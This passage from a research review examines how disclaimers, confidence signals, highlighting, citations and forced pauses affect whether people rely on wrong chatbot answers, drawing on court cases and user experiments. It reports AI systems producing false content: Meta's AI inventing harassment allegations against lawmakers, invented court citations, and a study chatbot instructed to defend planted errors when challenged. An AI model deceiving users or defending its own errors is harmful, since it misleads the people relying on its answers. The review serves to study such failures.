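In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot had given a customer. As Blanchard and colleagues recount, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and it held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The decision didn't depend on whether the chatbot carried a warning. But if publishing the correct information on the same site didn't protect the airline, a notice that the chatbot might be wrong seems unlikely to protect a company when users act on a false answer.

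Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to make AI-generated content identifiable. It doesn't require a warning that answers may be inaccurate. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026.

American state laws have a similar focus. According to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, their common baseline is that a chatbot must disclose that it isn't human if users could reasonably think otherwise. This disclosure is similar to the banner that had no detectable effect in the experiment on flattery, though the laws are meant to keep users from being deceived into thinking a chatbot is human, not to address false answers.

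New York came close to requiring a notice about accuracy. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to display a clear and conspicuous notice that its outputs may be inaccurate. The penalty was up to $1,000 for each user who didn't get the notice. A lawyer quoted in Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement* thought the bill would probably be the first such law in the country.

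Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. Campbell reports that she objected to it because it applied to every generative system regardless of context, including those producing artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. She said this breadth might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill. Clyde Vanel, one of its sponsors, hopes to agree on a compromise with the governor's office in 2027.

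Vanel and the other sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, introduced the bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the two of them. A notice to the chatbot's users would have given the lawmakers limited protection, because a user who reads that the output "may be inaccurate" still can't tell whether a particular accusation is false.

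## Confidence labels, hedged wording and highlighted passages

Readers of those invented allegations would have needed a mark on the allegations themselves to know which ones to doubt. An uncertainty signal can apply to a whole answer, as a hedge, a label or a number, or it can highlight the passages most likely to be wrong. In most experiments so far, these signals have changed how much people believe an answer more than how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The clearest exceptions are signals that mark the actual errors.

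### Hedged wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people medical questions. Some participants could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, and the researchers varied how those answers expressed doubt. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered participants' confidence in the system, reduced overreliance and made participants' own answers more accurate. Participants must therefore have avoided more mistakes by rejecting wrong answers than they made by rejecting right ones. If a system is nearly always right, hedging as often could do more harm than good.

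Impersonal hedges, which express uncertainty without saying whose it is, worked less well. Readers may think they describe the state of medical knowledge, in which case the AI's answer could still look like the best available. The persona that said Pew's data gave no "clear indication" of the group's opinions invited a similar misreading.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports this rate for many opening phrases, some of which appear below.

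| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" could be chance. The drop for the "not sure" phrases is far too large to be chance, but those phrases also contain "maybe", which may account for some of it. "Fairly sure" got the same result as "I would answer", so it hardly works as a warning.

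"I'm not sure" was also the most common hedge in the chat models' own output. If a model puts it before answers that have a 60% chance of being right, most readers may ignore them. A developer who wanted to convey 60% would need a milder phrase and would have to test it on users first.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

Hedges help only if they appear where the model is likely to be wrong, and a model's ordinary prose gives little hint of where that is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers, using 301 participants in the United States. In the first experiment, participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers computed each model's confidence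 from its internal probabilities, which participants didn't see.

In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Assuming the usual normal distributions, these figures correspond to a *d′* of roughly 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the participants. Most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves, so they had to rely on the text.

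In the second experiment, the explanations said that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came in three lengths. Participants' estimates followed this wording closely, but participants also believed long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than an answer with no reasons. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer above the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

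These figures support Kaate and colleagues' recommendation of short persona replies more directly than the team's own experiment did. But by the same figures, shorter replies make people more sceptical of every answer, including the true ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses where it did, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In that subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the default explanations. People who always got matched wording might learn to rely on it more, but this method can't show that.

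On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, but their better estimates in the matched subset didn't make these choices more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions. Knowing which answers to doubt didn't help them find the correct ones. It would have been enough for an unanswerable question such as Linda's, which has no correct answer to find.

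Telling a model to sound unsure can also produce new errors. In one question, a moving cart hits another cart and sticks to it, and the right answer was that the two then have the same velocity. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to express doubt, it justified its doubt by saying that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### What "85% confident" means to users

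A label or number beside the answer leaves the text alone, but users have to know what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was. They disagreed about what a figure such as 85% would mean, and several switched between meanings during the interview. The readings that the researchers describe have very different consequences:

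- The answer has an 85% chance of being right, so about 15 in every 100 such answers are wrong.
- About 85% of the answer is accurate, so nearly every such answer contains a mistake.
- About 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites, which is no guarantee that the source is right.
- The sources agree with one another to a large extent.
- The AI has already checked the answer, so the user doesn't need to.

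Someone who holds the last view will check less because of a signal meant to prompt checking. The interpretation about sources carries a different risk. Because the figures in Linda's reply came from the survey, the reply could score close to 100% under that interpretation and still not answer the question.

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because numbers seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage is vague unless the system explains how it calculated the number. They could forgive low confidence in an answer that turned out to be right, but not high confidence in a wrong one. One said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

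Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, and 59% thought so for everyday information. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways they checked an answer. About 45% were quite or extremely confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy themselves.

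### A large test of confidence labels

The same team's experiment suggests that such self-assurance is misplaced. Its 5,151 participants, also American adults who used AI monthly, each studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question in the conversation was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates, or how much labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day or to start labetalol at 500 mg twice daily, five times the correct dose.

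The researchers compared six versions of the screen. One had no signal, and another showed only source icons. The other four signalled high or low confidence with a small label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence alongside source icons. The low-confidence sentence for the plant, for example, warned that few sources gave the same instructions.

On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence signal 3.62. The signal therefore affected people's ratings about as much as the correctness of the answer did, and both effects were small. People believed both right and wrong answers more when the signal was high, and the size of the increase did not detectably differ between them.

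The researchers assigned the confidence level independently of whether the answer was right, so the signal carried no information about accuracy. The experiment therefore tests whether people respond to a confidence signal, but not whether a calibrated one would help them. As a rough estimate from its figures, if the two effects add up, a display that always showed high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones would widen the gap in perceived accuracy from about 0.15 points to 0.3. Individual ratings varied by about 0.9 points, so even a perfect signal would have little effect when users first saw it. They might give it more weight after seeing it prove right many times.

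The interviewees preferred numbers, but percentages produced the lowest initial trust and small labels the highest, although the difference was slight. Many of the displays did no better or worse than no signal. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence signals had weaker effects on medical answers, but they detected no interaction between topic and confidence level in their analysis of perceived accuracy. People did rate medical answers as less accurate overall.

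After participants learned whether the answer was right, trust rose by 0.45 points if it was and fell by 1.42 if it wasn't. The type of display no longer made a detectable difference. The change in trust was more negative after high-confidence signals than after low-confidence ones. The researchers link this to how harshly people judge confident mistakes, and suggest that designers may do better to err on the side of showing low confidence. But people who had seen a high-confidence signal tended to view the chatbot more favourably before they learned the result, so their trust also had more room to drop.

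Participants each saw only one answer and didn't have to act on it, which probably made the signals look weaker than they would be in regular use.

### A number that tracks the errors

People can use a confidence figure very well when it is informative and they learn whether each answer was right. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

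For the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer would have made the correct decision 70% of the time. The AI's right answers carried between 45% and 85% confidence, and its wrong ones between 20% and 55%. The best rule, accepting any answer with more than 45% confidence, would by calculation have led to the correct decision about 91% of the time. Participants reached 89%, so they had learned to use the confidence number almost as well as possible.

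This result differs sharply from the tiny effects in Warren and colleagues' experiment. In the betting game, people had an informative signal, money at stake, immediate feedback and nothing else to base their bets on. Ordinary chatbot users rarely get such feedback, and they read a fluent explanation that may sway them in the opposite direction from the signal.

### Later trust after a few bad signals

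Dhuliawala and colleagues gave other participants the same game, but with misleading confidence signals on questions 11 to 15. On those questions, one group saw wrong answers with at least 70% confidence, and another saw right answers with at most 40% confidence. The remaining 45 questions were normal.

After five confident mistakes, people bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. Right answers with low confidence lowered the bets less but cost participants nearly as much money. Earnings rose by about 5.2 cents a question in the control group, 4.2 cents after the underconfident answers and 4.0 cents after the overconfident ones. That is a reason to doubt the advice to err towards low confidence when both kinds of error have equal stakes, as they did here. The advice makes more sense for a drug dose,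 where following a wrong answer is far more harmful than looking up a right one.

The researchers also varied the number of confident mistakes. Bets fell detectably after three mistakes but not after one. After nine, participants partly recovered. They judged 72% of answers correctly up to the 40th question and 84% after it, but they kept betting about a cent less than the control group. Distrust also spread across topics. In a version that mixed mathematics with trivia, confident mistakes on one kind of question lowered bets on that kind by about one cent and on the other by about half a cent.

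All of this depends on people noticing the mistakes. Participants in the game learned of each one within seconds, but users who don't notice a chatbot's errors won't trust it less because of them, however confident it sounds.

### Highlighted passages in search results

Unlike a score for a whole answer, highlighting can show the user which sentence to check. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people research consumer choices using an AI search tool with and without highlighting. On a hard task, where the tool's first reply included unreliable information, 26% of people without highlighting reached the right decision, compared with 53% when the tool highlighted low-confidence information and 58% when it highlighted high-confidence information as well.

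On two routine tasks, where the tool was mostly reliable, accuracy was high with or without the marks. So the highlighting reduced overreliance without an obvious rise in underreliance, which most guardrails fail to do. However, this reduction was found on a single hard task. The marks probably worked because they highlighted the information that was wrong, and because people who had doubts could search again. People's average rating of the search experience fell from 4.2 without highlighting to 3.9 with low-confidence marks and 3.7 with both kinds.

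### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

Highlighting was less successful with medical questions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people with experience of AI eight hard yes-or-no questions. A version of GPT-4o had answered half of them wrongly. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability. The table adds *d′* and *c*, calculated here from the published rates.

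| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment (*d′*) | Readiness to reject (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Scores for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people with no display, whether it was right or wrong. Shading therefore reduced underreliance but increased overreliance by roughly as much. People who saw a score for the whole answer rejected correct answers more often and accepted wrong ones more often than people with no display, but that could be chance. Villavicencio and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between the groups, and no sign that any display changed the gap between how often people accepted right answers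 and how often they accepted wrong ones.

The diagram reduced how often people checked the AI's answers. People who saw it opened links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They didn't agree with the AI more often, and they were less sure of their own answers. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

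Poor signals may explain much of this. The researchers deliberately used uncertainty scores of the kind that current systems produce, without correcting them, and these often understate uncertainty when the answer is wrong. Some participants noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the software calculated uncertainty, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused their different effects. A red bar, a diagram and a page of shaded words might affect people differently even if they showed the same information.

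### Whether unmarked text gains undeserved belief

Red shading on doubtful words may make people accept more answers because readers who see a few dark words take the pale ones as approved. Villavicencio and colleagues propose something similar, describing word-level cues as giving local reassurance. If so, a false statement that the system failed to mark could be more convincing than it would be without highlighting.

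The evidence for this is indirect, because participants accepted or rejected whole answers and the study doesn't show how much they believed the unmarked parts. They may have been impressed by a system that showed its workings. A direct test would be to put the same unmarked false sentence in two answers, one with highlights elsewhere and one with no highlights, and ask people whether the sentence was true.

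The risk is greatest for errors to which the model assigns high probability. In Linda's reply, shading based on word probabilities might have flagged unusual phrasing, but the 72% came directly from the model's input and would probably have had little or no shading. Shading could not have flagged the missing survey question, because there were no words to shade.

Designers could avoid leaving text unmarked by colouring every phrase on a scale from doubtful to well supported. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which users trusted and preferred that design. This doesn't show that users caught more errors, though, and a confident error could still appear in the colour for well-supported text.

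### Highlighting errors or removing them

Do and Geyer avoided the problem of poor signals by using human labels. They gave each of 148 IBM employees four short biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. Human annotators had already labelled each claim in the biographies as true or false, and the researchers treated these labels as correct. On average, 43% of the claims were false.

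Each biography had five versions. For example, if the date and place in "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950" were wrong, one version left the sentence unchanged, one highlighted the false part in orange, and one highlighted the true part in blue. The fourth replaced the false part with "[..]", and the fifth replaced it with the vaguer "to another country in the 1950s". After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could open a Wikipedia link to check.

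| Version | Correct judgements | Trust (out of 5) | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| False parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

Highlighting exactly the false parts gave the worst result. The drop from 78% to 66% could be chance, but there was no sign of the large gain that perfectly accurate highlighting should have produced. Some participants may have thought orange marked important passages, since that is what people usually highlight. Others may have thought the colours made checking unnecessary. That would fit the lower use of the link, although that difference could also be chance.

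Removing the false parts or making them vague led to clearly more correct judgements than highlighting them. The vague version also reduced overreliance compared with highlighting, and underreliance did not detectably differ between any of the versions. Participants didn't rate the shortened answers as less complete or coherent.

The comparison favours removal in one respect, because participants who judged a false statement in those versions had no matching claim in the biography to mislead them. In a real product that is an advantage, since users can't accept a false claim they never see. But a real system would have to find the false parts itself, and it would delete some true ones. Do and Geyer acknowledge this drawback, which the two-answer check described earlier also had.

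Vague wording helps when a detail is wrong but a broader claim is true. It wouldn't have fixed Linda's reply, because neither "72%" nor "many in the group want accuracy" answers the question about AI-written posts.

### Highlighting compared with a disclaimer

Unlike a one-line disclaimer, highlighting requires an estimate of uncertainty for every word. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared the two with 400 people in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Each participant answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and guessed the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad. Accurate answers earned a bonus.

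A control group saw plain advice. Another group saw it with a standing disclaimer encouraging them to check it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. The remaining group got advice that only implied the answer, so they had to work out the last step themselves.

These designs reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked the advice less with it. Implied answers made people better at sticking to their own judgement when they should, but they took much longer. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to follow the AI, and only on the LSAT questions. There were just two of those, so the improvement might not carry over to others.

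These results suggest that highlighting individual words, based on the model's own uncertainty, gave people little help with reasoning problems. Such highlighting can miss a faulty step in an argument, because every word in that step may have been a likely one. Blanchard and colleagues call the results the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That slightly understates the effect of the disclaimer, which did better than the more elaborate designs in the one case where anything worked.

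Bo and colleagues also found that people generally judged their own decisions poorly. Their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had chosen well. Someone who has just been misled may therefore be less inclined to check than someone who hasn't.

### Several answers at once

An interface can also reveal the model's uncertainty by showing several answers to the same question, which should disagree if the model is guessing. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested this with 19 people, mostly graduate students. Each person considered one question with a single answer from GPT-4, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which matching phrases had the same colour.

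The researchers found no statistically significant effects on trust, workload or how human the system seemed, but with 19 participants they could have detected only large ones. The interviews are more useful. Participants treated agreement between answers as a sign of reliability, and one said that frequent disagreement would lower their trust, especially on an obscure subject. The same participant also took the variety as evidence that the system was "really knowledgeable", so ten different fabricated answers could impress such a reader more than a single one would.

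Agreement among answers can also mislead users. One question asked which of three unrelated women has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers in the published example open by naming Keira.

A user who read past the opening sentences would be more likely to notice reasons to doubt the answers. Two of the eight answers that begin with Keira later say that Clarissa has an elder brother, and another concludes that none of the women has one. These contradictions are a strong reason for doubt, and a user who saw only one answer might have missed them. But reading all ten explanations takes longer than solving the three-line puzzle.

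## Sources and tools for checking an answer

A link to a reliable page can save the user from comparing ten versions of an answer. Unlike uncertainty signals, sources and checking tools don't depend on the system's ability to detect its own errors. If a model makes the same mistake every time with full confidence, its confidence label won't help, but a linked page can still show the right answer. Sources make an answer easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues contrast them with explanations, which may make an answer feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate.

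A source doesn't help a user check an answer if the answer omits it, the user doesn't open it, or the page doesn't support the claim. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin recount, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited court decisions that an AI system invented. Linda's 72% is different because the Pew survey does contain a similar figure. A link to the survey would expose the fabricated answer only if it also showed the wording of the question behind that figure.

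### Sources, explanations and contradictions compared

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and they agreed with it in 9. (In the remaining case it gave no answer.)

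Participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Checking sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One question concerned grains of rice doubling on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer found the mistake by checking the sources. Others noticed contradictions, as when ChatGPT told one person that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each city had hosted them twice.

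The researchers then tested these features in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta also answered each question and was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

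The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's. Discernment (*d′*) and the last two columns are calculated here from the published rates. The final column assumes that people would respond the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment (*d′*) | Correct decisions, AI right 50% of the time | Correct decisions, AI right 90% of the time |
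|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People who saw only an answer, without an explanation or sources, accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, but people with sources still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

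Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. At the rates in the table, sources alone lead to more correct decisions than sources with an explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, people gain more from the extra right answers the explanation leads them to accept than they lose from the extra wrong ones, unless the wrong ones do much more harm.

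Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 without sources or an explanation). Some of that confidence was justified, because some people had used the sources to reject Theta's answer.

People could catch some errors without looking anything up, by noticing contradictions in the explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, from Theta, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

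Kim and colleagues didn't create these contradictions deliberately. They occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Seven in ten people accepted answers that the accompanying text disproved, only slightly fewer than the roughly 73% who accepted wrong answers with no explanation, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, which seems worthwhile given how many people accepted the contradicted answers.

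### Who opened the links

The 308 participants opened links for about a quarter of the answers that had them, and no more often when Theta was wrong. Of these participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Yazan and colleagues likewise found that some people always check and others never do. In the think-aloud study, participants opened links for 64% of the answers that had them, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

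People who opened a link still accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% for people who didn't. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so many readers must have missed the relevant facts or been unconvinced by them. People also spent longer on a question when they opened a link, averaging 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. A link straight to the relevant sentence might save some of that time and make the error harder to miss.

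### Trust in citations that don't support the answer

Most people don't open links, so a link may affect them mainly by making the answer look well researched. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 American adults read Google's AI-generated responses to questions about public affairs, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Reference links raised trust in the responses, with no detectable difference between valid links and broken, invalid or invented ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree.

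Links clearly raised trust on only three of the nine topics (inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI). They also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they encouraged some checking. Highlighting the AI's uncertainty led people to click less and spend less time on the results.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants saw random citations, taken from answers to other people's questions. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. That leaves a gain of about 0.13 for random citations, which could easily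 be chance, so these estimates hardly support the paper's claim that even random citations raised trust.

The two experiments' results on bad citations may differ because the bad citations were easier to spot in one than in the other. A reader can tell from the address that a recipe link doesn't belong under an answer about the moon, but an invented reference on the right subject may look fine until someone tries to open it. If so, citations that a language model invents would be more misleading than random ones, because the model makes them fit the topic.

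In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the chatbot wrote its answer first, and the software then searched Google for pages that resembled it. Even the relevant citations were therefore not what the answer was based on, and a page found this way may be about the right subject without supporting the claim.

Both teams measured trust rather than whether people accepted false answers. Kim and colleagues measured acceptance, but all of their sources were real and relevant. None of these experiments tested whether people accept false answers more often when they come with fake links, although citations could do the most harm in that case.

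### How often people check without being asked

In everyday conversations, chatbots often mention evidence without linking to it. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the replies they analysed, but written web addresses in only 1.33%. A manual check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false positives, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw on screen. Even so, when a chatbot writes "according to the official notice" without a link, the user has to find the notice.

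Users seldom asked the chatbot for evidence. When they had accepted one reply and then received another, 8.2% of their messages asked for support or confirmation and another 10.1% disputed the new reply. These figures exclude checks made outside the chat, which may be more frequent, since asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking in the survey by Warren and colleagues.

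Having a search engine on the screen isn't enough to make people check answers thoroughly. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 77 participants had a chatbot and a search page available while they ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the chatbot's account of the article and 20 in its travel advice, such as wrong admission prices, and told it to defend its errors if anyone challenged them.

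The software recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, and the researchers looked for patterns linked to how much false information ended up in people's work:

- **Copying.** In the travel task, people who relied on the chatbot most copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it least did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- **Reading the task first.** In the article and travel tasks, people who began by scrolling through the task page tended to keep fewer errors.
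- **Going back and forth.** In the ranking task, some people returned to the chatbot before placing each item. Those who relied on it less read its answer once, then did the ranking themselves.
- **Editing.** In the article task, people who relied on the chatbot less made small changes in particular places, while the others scrolled broadly and pasted long passages at the end.

The remaining pattern was the hesitation before acceptance described earlier. Liu and colleagues hope that software could use these patterns to step in only when someone seems to be relying too much on the AI. But a person who pastes a whole paragraph may have good reason to trust it, and the behaviour would look the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The patterns also differed between tasks, and the researchers found them by sorting through many clusters of behaviour, so the patterns need testing on new people.

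The experiment can't show how often people check answers by choice, because participants had 15 minutes per task, were told to use the chatbot, and knew they might be paid less if they didn't take the work seriously.

### A check button in a health chatbot

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether offering a check would help. They told 477 people that they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one of several sample questions and got false information back, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the assistant wrote in a more conversational style. According to the researchers, this style made people less inclined to see the assistant as mechanical and incapable of judgement.

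Participants also saw one of four versions of the screen. One had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had a check button that people had to click before continuing, one had an optional check button, and one had none of these. According to McVerry, nearly half of the people with the optional button checked the information. The icon didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button.

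This last result does not prove that checking works, because people who choose to click differ from people who don't. Suppose half of users are sceptical and rate the assistant's credibility at 3 out of 7, while the rest rate it at 5. If only the sceptics click a button that reveals nothing useful, the clickers will average 3, compared with 5 for the others and 4 for a group with no button. Clicking will seem to have lowered trust, even though the button changed nobody's mind.

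The relationship between clicking and trust varies across studies. Ding and colleagues found that people who checked citations trusted the answers less, whereas Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI search results more also clicked on them more. Some people click because they have doubts, and others because they are interested in what they read. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened links were less likely to accept errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with, so opening the links may not be the reason.

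Comparing everyone who was offered a button with everyone who wasn't avoids this problem, because chance decided who was in each group. In the invented example, both groups average 4, which correctly shows that the button did nothing. If the group with the optional button had averaged 3.7 instead, and half of its members had clicked, the effect on those who clicked would be 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6 points, assuming the button had no effect on people who ignored it. The required button allows a simpler test, since everyone in that group had to click.

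Checking plausibly helps, particularly when the false claim is as easy to refute as the one about ginger. However, every answer in the experiment was false, so the experiment didn't test whether a check button would reassure people about true answers, as it should, or make them doubt those too.

### Making people pause or answer first

An optional check doesn't help the half of users who ignore it. Designers can instead interrupt every user with what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

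The best-known test with AI predates today's chatbots. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained its choices. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to choose for themselves before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

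Together, these three interruptions made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than when the suggestions appeared immediately with an explanation, but people still followed some that they would probably have avoided on their own. People also tended to like and trust a design less, and find it harder, the more it reduced overreliance. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so the designs did less for people who were presumably more inclined to accept suggestions without thinking.

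Having users answer first may also work better for meals than for factual questions, where they often have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. For a persona such as Linda, it would make more sense to show users the relevant survey questions and ask whether any covers what they want to know.

Waiting time adds up because a pause applies to every answer, including the good ones. With a 30-second pause, someone who asks 20 questions a day would wait ten minutes in total. Suppose 5% of the answers are errors the user would otherwise accept, and the pause leads the user to catch one in ten of them. The pause then prevents one accepted error in every 200 answers, which takes 100 minutes of waiting. If half the answers were errors of this kind, preventing one would take only ten minutes. Users annoyed by the pause can also switch to a chatbot that doesn't make them wait.

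A pause on every reply is therefore hard to justify for film recommendations or first drafts. It makes more sense for drug doses and for questions the system often gets wrong. For work that ends in a single consequential step, designers could put the pause just before that step instead. A lawyer could ask a chatbot questions without interruption, then have to open each cited case before filing. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have treated invented citations as failures of professional verification, so the lawyer would have to check the cases anyway.

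## Whether false answers are shared and remembered

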